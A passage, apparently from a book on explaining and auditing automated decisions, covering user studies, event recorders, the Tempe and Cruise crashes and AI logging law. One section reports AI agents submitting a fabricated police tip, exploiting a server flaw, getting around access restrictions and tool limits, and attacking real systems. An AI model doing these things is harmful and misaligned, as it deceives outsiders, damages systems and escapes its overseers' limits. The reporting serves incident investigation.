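People who cannot test a system themselves depend on someone else, often the developer, to test it and explain the results. The developer may have reasons to be vague, but explanations also go wrong when the developer has nothing to hide and is trying to help.

### An eye test explained by 194 developers

Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 students on a graduate course in software engineering and machine learning to explain an imaginary medical device. Few were beginners, and 63 per cent had already done data science in a job, an internship or research. The device used images of the eye to grade diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Nurses and volunteers would use it in mobile clinics and patients'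 homes. Each student received a trained model and had to write a general guide to the device and an explanation of a single diagnosis, about eight hours' work in all.

The researchers judged that 88 per cent of the explanations would make sense only to someone who knew machine learning. Students wrote about "kappa" and "confusion matrices", two ways of summarising a model's right and wrong answers, whereas a nurse would want to know how many sick patients the device misses. In the first round, nearly all the explanations of a diagnosis included a picture of the eye with some areas marked. Almost half of the explanations did not indicate what such marks meant. One student printed the Shapley values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

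Rules did little to improve this. The first 124 students received a written policy as guidance, and neither its length nor its stated purpose made much difference. The other 70 were graded partly on following the policy, and they complied with more of it, for instance by describing the device's limitations more often. But the share of patient explanations that required knowledge of machine learning fell only slightly, from 87.7 to 85.7 per cent. The policy also required language that a 14-year-old could read, and only four of the patient explanations passed a standard readability test. Almost every student found it hard to write clearly. One objected that "perfect English and documentation skills aren't typically required of software experts".

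No nurse or patient read the explanations, so the 88 per cent is an estimate by researchers who had interviewed nurses and patients. The students also lacked the medical colleagues they would have had in a company. But they had just attended lectures on explaining AI, which many working developers have not.

A few students wrote good explanations. One told the patient that the scan showed a serious condition, described the abnormal blood vessels growing in the retina, and urged a prompt visit to an eye specialist. Even the good explanations contained more than the clinicians Nahar and colleagues consulted would have liked. By clinical norms, a patient needs the result, the next step and a number to call with questions. Such a note would help her act, but it would not let her work out whether the model had misread her eye, so she would need the phone number to ask about that.

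### Developers misread their own tools

Some of the students had misunderstood the explanation software itself, and people with more experience misunderstand it too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model, a readable model that fits a separate curve to each input and adds the results. The researchers had planted common faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, so the model's predictions jumped at that age.

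Only four of the 11 participants showed suspicion about this. One of the others decided that it made sense, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." On average, participants noticed 2.5 of six problems but rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Only 5.6 per cent accurately described what the score on a chart for a single prediction meant. A further 16.4 per cent were partly right, 23.4 per cent repeated the label on the axis, and 54.6 per cent did not understand it. Those who misunderstood often took the score for the model's prediction. A developer who made that mistake with the refused loan applicant would read the −0.12 for her time at her address as a forecast about her, rather than as the amount that input contributed to her score.

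About half of the people in the survey saw charts with rearranged labels, which made the least important inputs appear to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the correct charts, but they were not significantly more likely to voice a suspicion, and they considered the model about as ready for use as the other group did.

Experience helped somewhat. People who had worked with machine learning longer read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Participants also read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's. Even so, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), which tested a different tool on ten practitioners, found that most could use it but struggled with background ideas, such as how common each outcome is before one looks at the case. It recommends good tutorials even for experts.

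### What the developer knows and the reader does not

A developer who reads the charts correctly still has to write for someone who has never seen one. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argue in *Explainable AI* that most AI researchers build explanations for themselves, much as programmers left in charge of design produce software that suits programmers. They based this on what they call a light scan of the literature, but the eye-test experiment turned out as they would have predicted.

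Developers also get little feedback. A doctor who explains a diagnosis face to face can see when the patient is lost. Chiyah Garcia, Lopes and Hastie (2020) point out in *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* that a designer reaches users only through the finished system, which they may interpret differently from the designer.

Lay readers may also lack both the statistics and the knowledge of the field that they need, as Grote and Paulo object. A simple calculation shows how much the statistics matter. Suppose that an eye test gives the right answer for 90 per cent of people with the disease and 90 per cent of people without it, and that one person in ten has it. Out of 1,000 people, 100 have the disease and the test flags 90 of them. The other 900 are healthy, and the test wrongly flags 90 of those too. So

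Pr(disease | flagged) = 90 / (90 + 90) = 50%

The developer can truthfully write that the test is 90 per cent accurate. A patient with a positive result may well conclude that her chance of being ill is 90 per cent, when it is actually 50 per cent.

A separate obstacle is that users may not know the field in which the system is used. In the eye-test experiment, 22 per cent of the explanations for patients used medical terms such as "neovascularization" without explaining them. A picture with a marked patch of retina has the same problem, because an eye specialist can judge whether the patch looks diseased but the patient can't.

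Developers also do not always know what non-experts want to know. *Information That Matters* (2024) notes that researchers had not studied in depth what people affected by automated decisions need to know, so explanations rarely meet those needs. According to Nahar and colleagues, end users tend to say they do not want technical detail and would rather know that a model is in use, what data it relies on and whether outsiders have audited it.

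### Short answers and many small causes

People also expect explanations to take a certain form. Kaur and colleagues write that Tim Miller, in his 2019 review of the social sciences, describes human explanations as contrastive, selected and social, and advises that probabilities seldom help.

A contrastive explanation gives the reason one thing happened instead of another. The refused loan applicant may want to know why her neighbour got a loan and she did not. Suppose he has the same income and debt but has lived at his address for four years instead of one. He scores 0.52 on the bank's three-input formula, which is enough for approval. "You moved more recently" is then a complete answer. But she may be comparing herself with her sister, who has the same debt and also moved a year ago, but earns $42,000 instead of $30,000. The sister also scores 0.52, and the complete answer is now income.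 The developer can answer either question briefly and accurately, but has to know which one the applicant is asking.

This gets much harder with a large model. If the model had 1,000 inputs and the neighbour differed from the applicant on 400 of them, each with a tiny effect on the score, no single difference would explain why the decisions differed. The developer would have to pick a few to mention. People often do this in conversation, using mental shortcuts, and a developer who does the same may choose the causes that sound most sensible over those with the largest effects.

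In a good explanation, the speaker adapts to the listener, leaving out what she already knows and answering her next question. A developer, however, has to write one text for thousands of strangers. Counterfactual explanations are the easiest to write for such an audience because they need no statistics. Huang and Grote note that children learn, at some point between the ages of five and twelve, to reason about how things might have gone differently.

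### Feeling informed

Even when a developer explains a system well and readers say they understand it, they may still be unable to predict what it will do, notice when it is wrong, or make better decisions with its help. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another, though studies often treat them as the same.

Chromik and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, compared how well people thought they understood a model with how well they could predict it. Participants imagined that they were lending money through a website and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default. Colours showed the Shapley value of each entry. Participants could also bring up new requests and try out invented applicants. Forty people took part with a supervisor on a video call, and 107 took part online by themselves. Most had no practical knowledge of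 AI. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points:

| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | (not asked) | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After trying to predict its output | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing how they had done | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The prediction test had eight questions. Supervised participants explored the explanations for about ten minutes and got 2.85 questions right on average, while online participants explored them for about four minutes and got 2.66 right. Guessing would give an average of 1.86, so both groups did only about one question better than chance. Even that difference may not be due to the explanations, because nobody took the test without having seen them.

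People believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it or use the knowledge, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. The online participants ended up rating their understanding lower than before they saw any explanation. Part of the trouble was that the coloured table made the inputs look independent, although they affected one another. Some participants remembered a striking combination, such as self-employed applicants in rural areas being high risk, but missed that another input, such as gender, also played a part. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) therefore argues that explanations should also be designed to stop readers from inferring things the explanations do not contain.

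More information can also make people feel worse. In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec ran an experiment in an online course where students graded one another's essays and software corrected the results for harsh and lenient graders. The 103 students saw one of three messages with their grade, then rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how far they trusted their peers. The average of these ratings gave a trust score from 0 to 6:

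| Information shown | Grade lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and how the software adjusts it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus each peer's grade and the adjustment | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed students who read a short account of the procedure trusted the system 0.70 points more than those who read none, but those who also saw the extra figures trusted it less than either group. Kizilcec concludes that designers should aim for a moderate amount of information. The table supports this only weakly. The short account closed the gap between disappointed and satisfied students partly because satisfied students who read it trusted the system less (3.70 against 4.18), although that difference may be due to chance. All the figures are rough, since each is based on about 17 people on average. The study also did not test whether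 the students who trusted their grades had good reason to.

### Predicting the model and missing its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 lay people and mostly found that those who could see how a model worked were worse at catching its errors.

Participants estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a model. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

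In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict before they saw its answer. Those who saw the two-input formula did much better than the rest. The size of such a difference in standard deviations, d, follows approximately from the test statistic t and the sizes of the two groups:

d = t × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

By this measure, the advantage was large, about 0.9 in the first experiment and 1.0 in the second. But the formula had to be simple. People who saw the eight-input formula predicted the model less accurately than every other group, including those who saw no formula. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found something similar in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They asked 1,000 people to work out the output of models that experts usually consider readable, and accuracy fell as the number of arithmetical operations rose.

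The test for noticing mistakes was an odd flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model ignored the mismatch and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, so its price was far too high. Someone who had seen the formula had everything she needed to spot this. The table shows how much closer to the inflated price people stayed when they could see the formula, in standard deviations calculated the same way:

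| Experiment | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2: prices scaled down to US levels | 0.34 |
| 3: people made their own estimate first | about 0 |
| 4: no warning about the odd flat | 0.37 |
| 4: with a warning | about 0 |

These effects are small to moderate, but they go in the wrong direction in three separate groups of people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula took up attention people would otherwise have given to the flat. In the first two experiments, people who could not see the formula also made a mistake that helped them. They assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, underestimated its prediction, and then stayed near their own guess when they estimated the price. This mistake cannot fully explain the effect, because the effect remained when the fourth experiment left out the guessing.

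Knowing the formula still helps someone who has time to study it. The researchers designed the odd flat by reading the formula and seeing that it put too much weight on bathrooms. An auditor could do the same, but a buyer working through a dozen flats in one sitting probably would not.

### Making better decisions

People who had the model's help estimated the prices of ordinary flats more accurately than people without it. Seeing a simple formula did not further improve their accuracy, and they would have done best by copying the model's answer.

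In many studies that credit explanations with better decisions, the explanations may have helped only by getting people to follow an AI that was more accurate than they were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) reviews eight earlier experiments in which people made decisions with the help of an AI system and its explanations. The person and the AI together never beat the AI alone. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0 per cent of the time.

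The paper's own experiment used an AI system about as accurate as the people. Around 100 people in each group judged whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative. Other groups judged book reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. Correct answers earned a bonus. For the beer reviews, the results were:

| Who decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
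| Person who saw the AI's answer and its confidence | 89% |
| The same, with the most influential words highlighted | 88% |

People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but the highlighting did not significantly change their accuracy (89 versus 88 per cent). Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy for books or law questions either.

The averages combine two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right but, for beer reviews and law questions, less accurate when it was wrong. For example, a review may start with praise and end with a complaint. If the AI labels it positive and highlights the praise, a hurried reader may stop there and miss the complaint. For book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong, possibly because most people could see the AI's mistakes for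 themselves and learned to be wary.

People also liked explanations that did not help them. In the beer task, 70 per cent of participants who saw highlighted passages chosen by a researcher by hand found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw no explanation. The highlights did not make participants more accurate, so a company that relied on a user survey would wrongly conclude that the explanations worked.

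The AI in this experiment was wrong about one review in six. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on such a task, so the person checking it would have less practice at disagreeing. An explanation that makes a wrong answer more convincing could then do more harm each time the model is wrong. People can also defer too much to a score given without an explanation. In *From Opacity to Transparency*, a study of AI-scored interviews, evaluators who saw the AI's scores stayed close to them and discounted their own judgement, even though the scores did not distinguish honest from deceptive behaviour.

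### Remedies tested on users

A plain warning worked best. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' fourth experiment, some people saw a warning in red that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates moved away from the model's inflated price by an extra 0.33 standard deviations for the flat in the table and 0.35 for an even stranger one. For the stranger flat, people who saw the formula may still have been at a slight disadvantage after the warning (0.16, not significant). The researchers knew which flats were odd because they had invented them. A real product would need a way to detect unusual cases, and the researchers suggest training a second model to do it.

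Asking people to decide first is promising but less certain. In the third experiment, participants priced all 12 flats before learning that there would be a model, and seeing the formula afterwards did no harm. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate first. They compared two experiments that also differed in other ways, including how much practice people had.

Everyone who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain from 82 to 89 per cent on beer reviews came from showing the confidence. Some people certainly used the number. About a quarter of those who mentioned it reported a cut-off, mostly between 80 and 100 per cent, below which they distrusted the AI. A cut-off works only if the confidence is accurate, and the researchers had to correct the network's figures before showing them. It also gives no protection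 against mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence.

The same researchers varied the explanation with the AI's confidence. When confidence was high, the display highlighted only the evidence for the AI's answer, and when it was low, it also highlighted evidence for the opposite answer. People became less inclined to follow the AI when it was unsure, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who doubts a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

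Interactive exploration raised people's confidence in their understanding more clearly than it raised their understanding. In Chromik and colleagues' online group, people's average rating of their own understanding rose by 0.42 points on the seven-point scale after they used the interactive table, but they could predict little in the later test. However, Chromik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cheng and others in which interactive explanations improved both perceived and measured understanding.

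Conversation should suit people better than a fixed text, since they can ask about whatever confuses them. One data scientist observed by Kaur and colleagues wished the tool could follow up on its own charts. The measured benefits are modest so far. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues report that a chat assistant marginally improved understanding among operators of remote vehicles, and that the amount of information and the way the assistant conveyed it mattered. Schmude and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, note that visual, textual and dialogue formats have had inconsistent effects on novices, partly because participants start with different views of the subject. A language model can now hold such a conversation with anyone, but its fluent account of a decision may be wrong about what produced the decision.

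Layered detail means giving everyone a short explanation and letting those who want more ask for it. One reason to do this, given by Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, is that different groups need different explanations, and too little information leaves people dissatisfied while too much overloads them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's formula until the user asks to see it, but they did not test this. Kizilcec's 0.70-point gain is only indirect support for layered detail, because students could not choose how much information they got.

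Asking people to explain the model themselves can reduce overconfidence. After writing 50 to 100 words on how the loan model worked, Chromik and colleagues' supervised participants lowered their self-ratings by 0.65 points on average. The online participants spent less time on the task and lowered theirs by only 0.14, which was not significant. A developer could use the same exercise to test a draft. For example, ten nurses could read the guide to the eye-screening device and then describe in their own words when they would distrust its result. Their answers would expose gaps that asking whether the guide was clear would miss.

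## Records that let investigators reconstruct a decision

An accident investigator has far more time than a passenger and can spend more than a year studying six seconds of driving, but has only the records to work from.

### The ethical black box

Large aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed similar recorders for robots and other autonomous systems. Their paper, *The case for an ethical black box*, describes a device that continuously records a robot's sensor readings and internal status, and argues that investigators will need it to find out how and why a robot caused an accident. The name is confusing because this kind of black box is meant to make a machine less opaque.

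The researchers built trial recorders for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, and then wrote a draft specification, according to Robohub's *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (2022). *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out what a recorder should store for robots that interact with people. One entry identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person with contact details, another is an index, and the rest are time-stamped records of what the robot sensed, decided and did. By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds, camera images every ten seconds or less often, and users' commands whenever they occur. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

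A separate field records the robot's decisions, each with a code number and, optionally, a reason. In the draft's example, a robot turns left and logs code 0020 with the words "obstacle detected". Somebody has to program the robot to supply those words. That would be easy for R5, the robot in the Bath experiments, because its drives have names, but a robot running a learned policy might have to leave the reason blank.

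Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't interfere with the robot. This conflicts with Winfield and colleagues' hope that a robot could use the log to answer a user who asks "Why did you just do that?" They admit in a footnote that the robot would have to read its own recorder to do so.

The log is meant for accident investigators, and for designers and operators who are looking for faults. The draft specifies formats and timing but does not specify who may demand the data. It also does little to stop tampering. Each record ends with a checksum, a short number computed from the contents, which reveals accidental damage. But the checksum is non-cryptographic, so anyone who edits a record on purpose can compute a new one to match. If an operator had to publish a commitment to each day's log, of the kind Kroll and colleagues proposed for the visa lottery, outsiders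 could detect a later change.

The default timing suits a slow robot. A car at 45 mph (72 km/h) covers 40 metres in two seconds.

### A scale of transparency for each audience

A recorder serves investigators, but a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) covers other audiences as well. *IEEE P7001* (2021), a paper with Winfield as lead author, describes the draft. It names five audiences: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. Each has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, and an assessor checks whether the system has the property that a level requires. For robots, two of the scales look like this in shortened form:

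| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | An interactive simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
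| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The investigators' levels build on one another. The users' levels don't, so a manufacturer may offer a simulation in place of a manual.

The paper applies the scales to two invented products. A talking teddy bear reaches level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up, and level 2 for investigators because it keeps a log. A hospital vacuum cleaner needs level 3 for investigators. The paper argues that reasons are unnecessary for the vacuum cleaner because it has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same argument, robots that learn most need level 4, which is also hardest to achieve for them.

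A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a claim of compliance alone gives a buyer almost no information. *IEEE P7001* calls such a claim misleading and says the level should be stated for every audience. It also says that some of the higher levels need techniques that are not yet ready. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of an action. Language models have since made level 3 for users look easy, because a robot with one can always answer "why?", but a fluent answer that misreports those causes would not qualify. IEEE (2022) published the final version that March as a voluntary standard.

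### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from data the software had recorded. The following timeline comes from its *Vehicle Automation Report*. The first detection came from radar, and the later classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light.

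| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classified as | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (by radar) | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | – | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown, several times each | Stationary or along the next lane |
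| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around it, and the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; a warning sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | The driver takes the wheel |

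The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected the woman when the car was about 110 metres away, but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted each object's path from the object's previous positions and a goal that depended on its classification. It assigned vehicles and bicycles in a lane the goal of following that lane, but assigned unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary.

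Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's previous positions. It therefore treated a person walking steadily towards the car's lane as a series of new objects, each either standing still or about to travel along its own lane. The NTSB adds that the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The delay in braking was deliberate. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the software would brake up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded a warning and began to slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have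 made the impact less severe.

Calculations from the logged speeds show that, of these two design choices, losing the motion history did more damage than the one-second delay. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from where it hit her. It needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within its own braking limits, 26 while the braking built up and 16 at full strength. With a correct prediction at that moment, it could have stopped without emergency braking. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it had only about 22 metres left, so braking at once could have reduced the speed of the impact but not prevented it.

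Uber later changed its software to keep an object's previous positions after a change of classification and to stop suppressing braking. The company ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version and reported that it classified the woman correctly at a distance of 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time. Uber conducted this test itself. The new version also included other changes, so the result does not show how much either fix contributed.

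### Which findings depended on the log

The log showed that the car's sensors had detected the woman and that the prediction was at fault. An investigator with only the speed and brake position would have seen that the car hardly slowed down, and might well have concluded that the sensors had missed her. A company acting on that conclusion would have bought better sensors, which would not have solved the problem.

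Investigators also used the log to criticise the design. In its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the software's known limitations, including its inability to predict the path of someone crossing in the middle of a block. It also found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads more dangerous. The investigators got the timing for these findings from the log, but they also needed to know the rules behind its entries, such as the one-second suppression.

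The official probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road, and the evidence for it came mainly from other records. Video from inside the car showed her looking down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television show. Drivers used a tablet on the console to report problems, and its log showed that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash and that it had not prompted her to do anything.

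The findings about Uber as an organisation needed other evidence, because no log of the software's decisions would have revealed the company's failures. Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it rarely checked the videos to see whether its drivers were paying attention. The NTSB listed these failures as contributing to the crash.

A short communication delay left a gap in an otherwise detailed log, so the data do not show whether the planned slowdown began before the driver took the wheel.

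In Bovens's terms, the NTSB is only part of a forum. It can question the company and judge what happened, but it does not assign blame, and US law bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

### What a log of a learned policy leaves out

The Tempe log was informative because engineers had divided the software into named steps and connected them with rules they could explain. An entry such as "bicycle, stationary" made sense to an investigator who knew that a new classification erased the motion history. The log records the repeated changes in classification between "vehicle" and "unknown", but not what in the lidar data caused each one.

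A driving model that turns camera images directly into a path may have no entry for "bicycle". Its log could contain the images, the path and perhaps a written sentence about the scene. But Manalu and colleagues found that such sentences can have little influence on the path. Engineers could also record the activity inside the network, but the tools for interpreting it are not yet reliable.

The reasons a system logs for its decisions can mislead investigators. *IEEE P7001* reports that its drafters disagreed over whether a system should interpret its own behaviour or supply only the raw data, since an interpretation may introduce errors and bias. Investigators are better off with both, because they can then check the interpretation against the data.

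The best use of a learned policy's log may be to rerun the decision. If the log includes the exact inputs, the model version and any random numbers the model used, investigators can reproduce the decision and then change one thing at a time. For example, they could remove the bicycle from the scene or add a crosswalk under the woman's feet. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to find the reasons for odd behaviour in language models, and it can supply some of the explanation that a log lacks.

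Investigators can rerun a decision only if someone kept the model that made it. The NTSB could name the exact software version in the Tempe car, but a system that keeps learning, like Matthias's lifts, would need a saved copy for every decision that anyone might later question. A rerun also cannot show how other people would have reacted to a different decision. If the car had slowed down earlier, the woman might have hurried or stopped, but the recorded data contain only what she actually did.

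### Who holds the record

The NTSB's timeline came from Uber rather than from a sealed recorder. The company gave investigators a summary of the data and, when they asked, a playback of the sensor readings. One manager from Uber and one from Volvo sat in the agency's working group on the car's automation. This arrangement gives investigators expert help, but it also makes them depend on the company they are investigating.

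A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed the risk. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise had video of all this, and many of its staff knew about the dragging by the next day, when the company met regulators.

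California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it the video only up to the first stop. Cruise insisted it had played the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired to review the matter found that staff had tried to play all of it over a poor internet connection, and had not pointed out the dragging to the regulators. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024 the company admitted that it had given federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

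The record was good enough to reconstruct the crash, but regulators could see only what Cruise showed them. A legal right to copy the original data directly from the car might have helped, though a more detailed log would not have.

The evidence may also be spread across several companies. Velodyne made the Tempe car's lidar, whose processor handled the data first. Uber wrote the driving software. Volvo built the car and its emergency braking system, which shut down whenever Uber's software was driving. According to the Vehicle Automation Report, Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. To find out whether Volvo's system would have prevented the crash, an investigator needs data from both Uber and Volvo.

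### AI agents and a false tip to the police

AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, usually leave a fuller record than a car does. The transcript of a run can contain the instructions, the pages the agent read, its written reasoning and every action it took. But the transcript may go unread if nothing prompts someone to open it, as a crash does with a plane's flight recorder.

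On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page contained no description. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

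Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police first heard of the tip on 7 October, when Anthropic told them. That was 81 days after the event. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Bot Mutiny puts that delay at two months.

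The police had only the tip, and its text gave no sign that a machine had written it. The transcript was at Anthropic, where nobody acted on it for weeks. IEEE's lowest level of transparency for the public requires a system to identify itself at the start of an interaction. If the tip had begun "I am an AI system", the police would have known at once that a machine had written it.

The false tip was one of several cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and says it notified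 each agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These reasons are sensible, but without the names outsiders cannot check the company's judgement against the records.

Finding such cases requires searching a huge number of records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covers an earlier investigation, into Claude models that attacked real systems during security tests. At a minute per transcript, one person reading day and night would need more than 900 years, so software has to do most of the reading, and an investigator will see only what it flags. All four incidents also involved a second company, an outside partner that had built the tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected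 them to the real internet.

The transcripts let Anthropic test whether Claude Mythos 5 carried out one of these attacks only because it believed it was in a simulation. Investigators edited the transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, then ran the model again. It still attacked, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. The false belief therefore did not fully explain the attack. Nobody could have established this from the original transcript alone. Anthropic published the original transcript so that others could repeat the analysis.

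### What the law requires companies to record

Vehicle recorders are common, but most record little about decisions. Since July 2024, the European Union has required every new car sold there to have an event data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and braking from the seconds around a crash. US law does not require a recorder, but it specifies what one must store. A December 2024 federal rule extends the required pre-crash record from 5 seconds, sampled twice a second, to 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second, and gives manufacturers several years to comply.

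These recorders would have given the Tempe investigators the car's speed but not its classifications of the woman. A United Nations regulation for cars that can keep their lane without supervision requires a separate log of when the system was switched on, when it asked the driver to take over and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. Investigators can use that log to establish whether the person or the software was driving, but not why the software acted as it did.

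In the United States, the data in a car's event data recorder belong to the owner or lessee, and anyone else generally needs consent or a court order to read them. European rules require the data to be anonymous and allow authorities to use them only for accident research and analysis, so the data are less useful for holding a particular company to account.

The EU's AI Act has broader logging duties, which cover high-risk systems such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act does not expressly require them to include the reasons for a decision, and for most systems it does not list what each entry should contain. The Act set an August 2026 start for most high-risk uses, but the EU has moved to postpone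 it to December 2027. The logging duties do not apply directly to cars, which have their own safety legislation.

Both the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it must keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". Six months would have been long enough for the Philadelphia tip, but not for a pattern of discrimination that takes years to emerge. The condition about control is a bigger weakness, because the personnel department in Loi and Spielkamp's example might rent its ranking software over the internet and control no logs. The rejected candidate would then be entitled to answers from an employer that has no record of how the software ranked her, while the supplier that has the record would have no obligation to her.

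## What the law says must be explained and whether it helps people challenge a decision

Like an employer that rents ranking software, a lender that buys credit scores deals with the applicant, but another company knows how the score was calculated. The EU's Court of Justice took up this problem in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's leading credit agency.

A lender refused someone a loan because of a poor credit score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it supplied the score and an outline of its method but kept the weights secret. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

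The dispute was about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where it allows such a decision, the person can generally contest it, give their own view and ask for a human to step in. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

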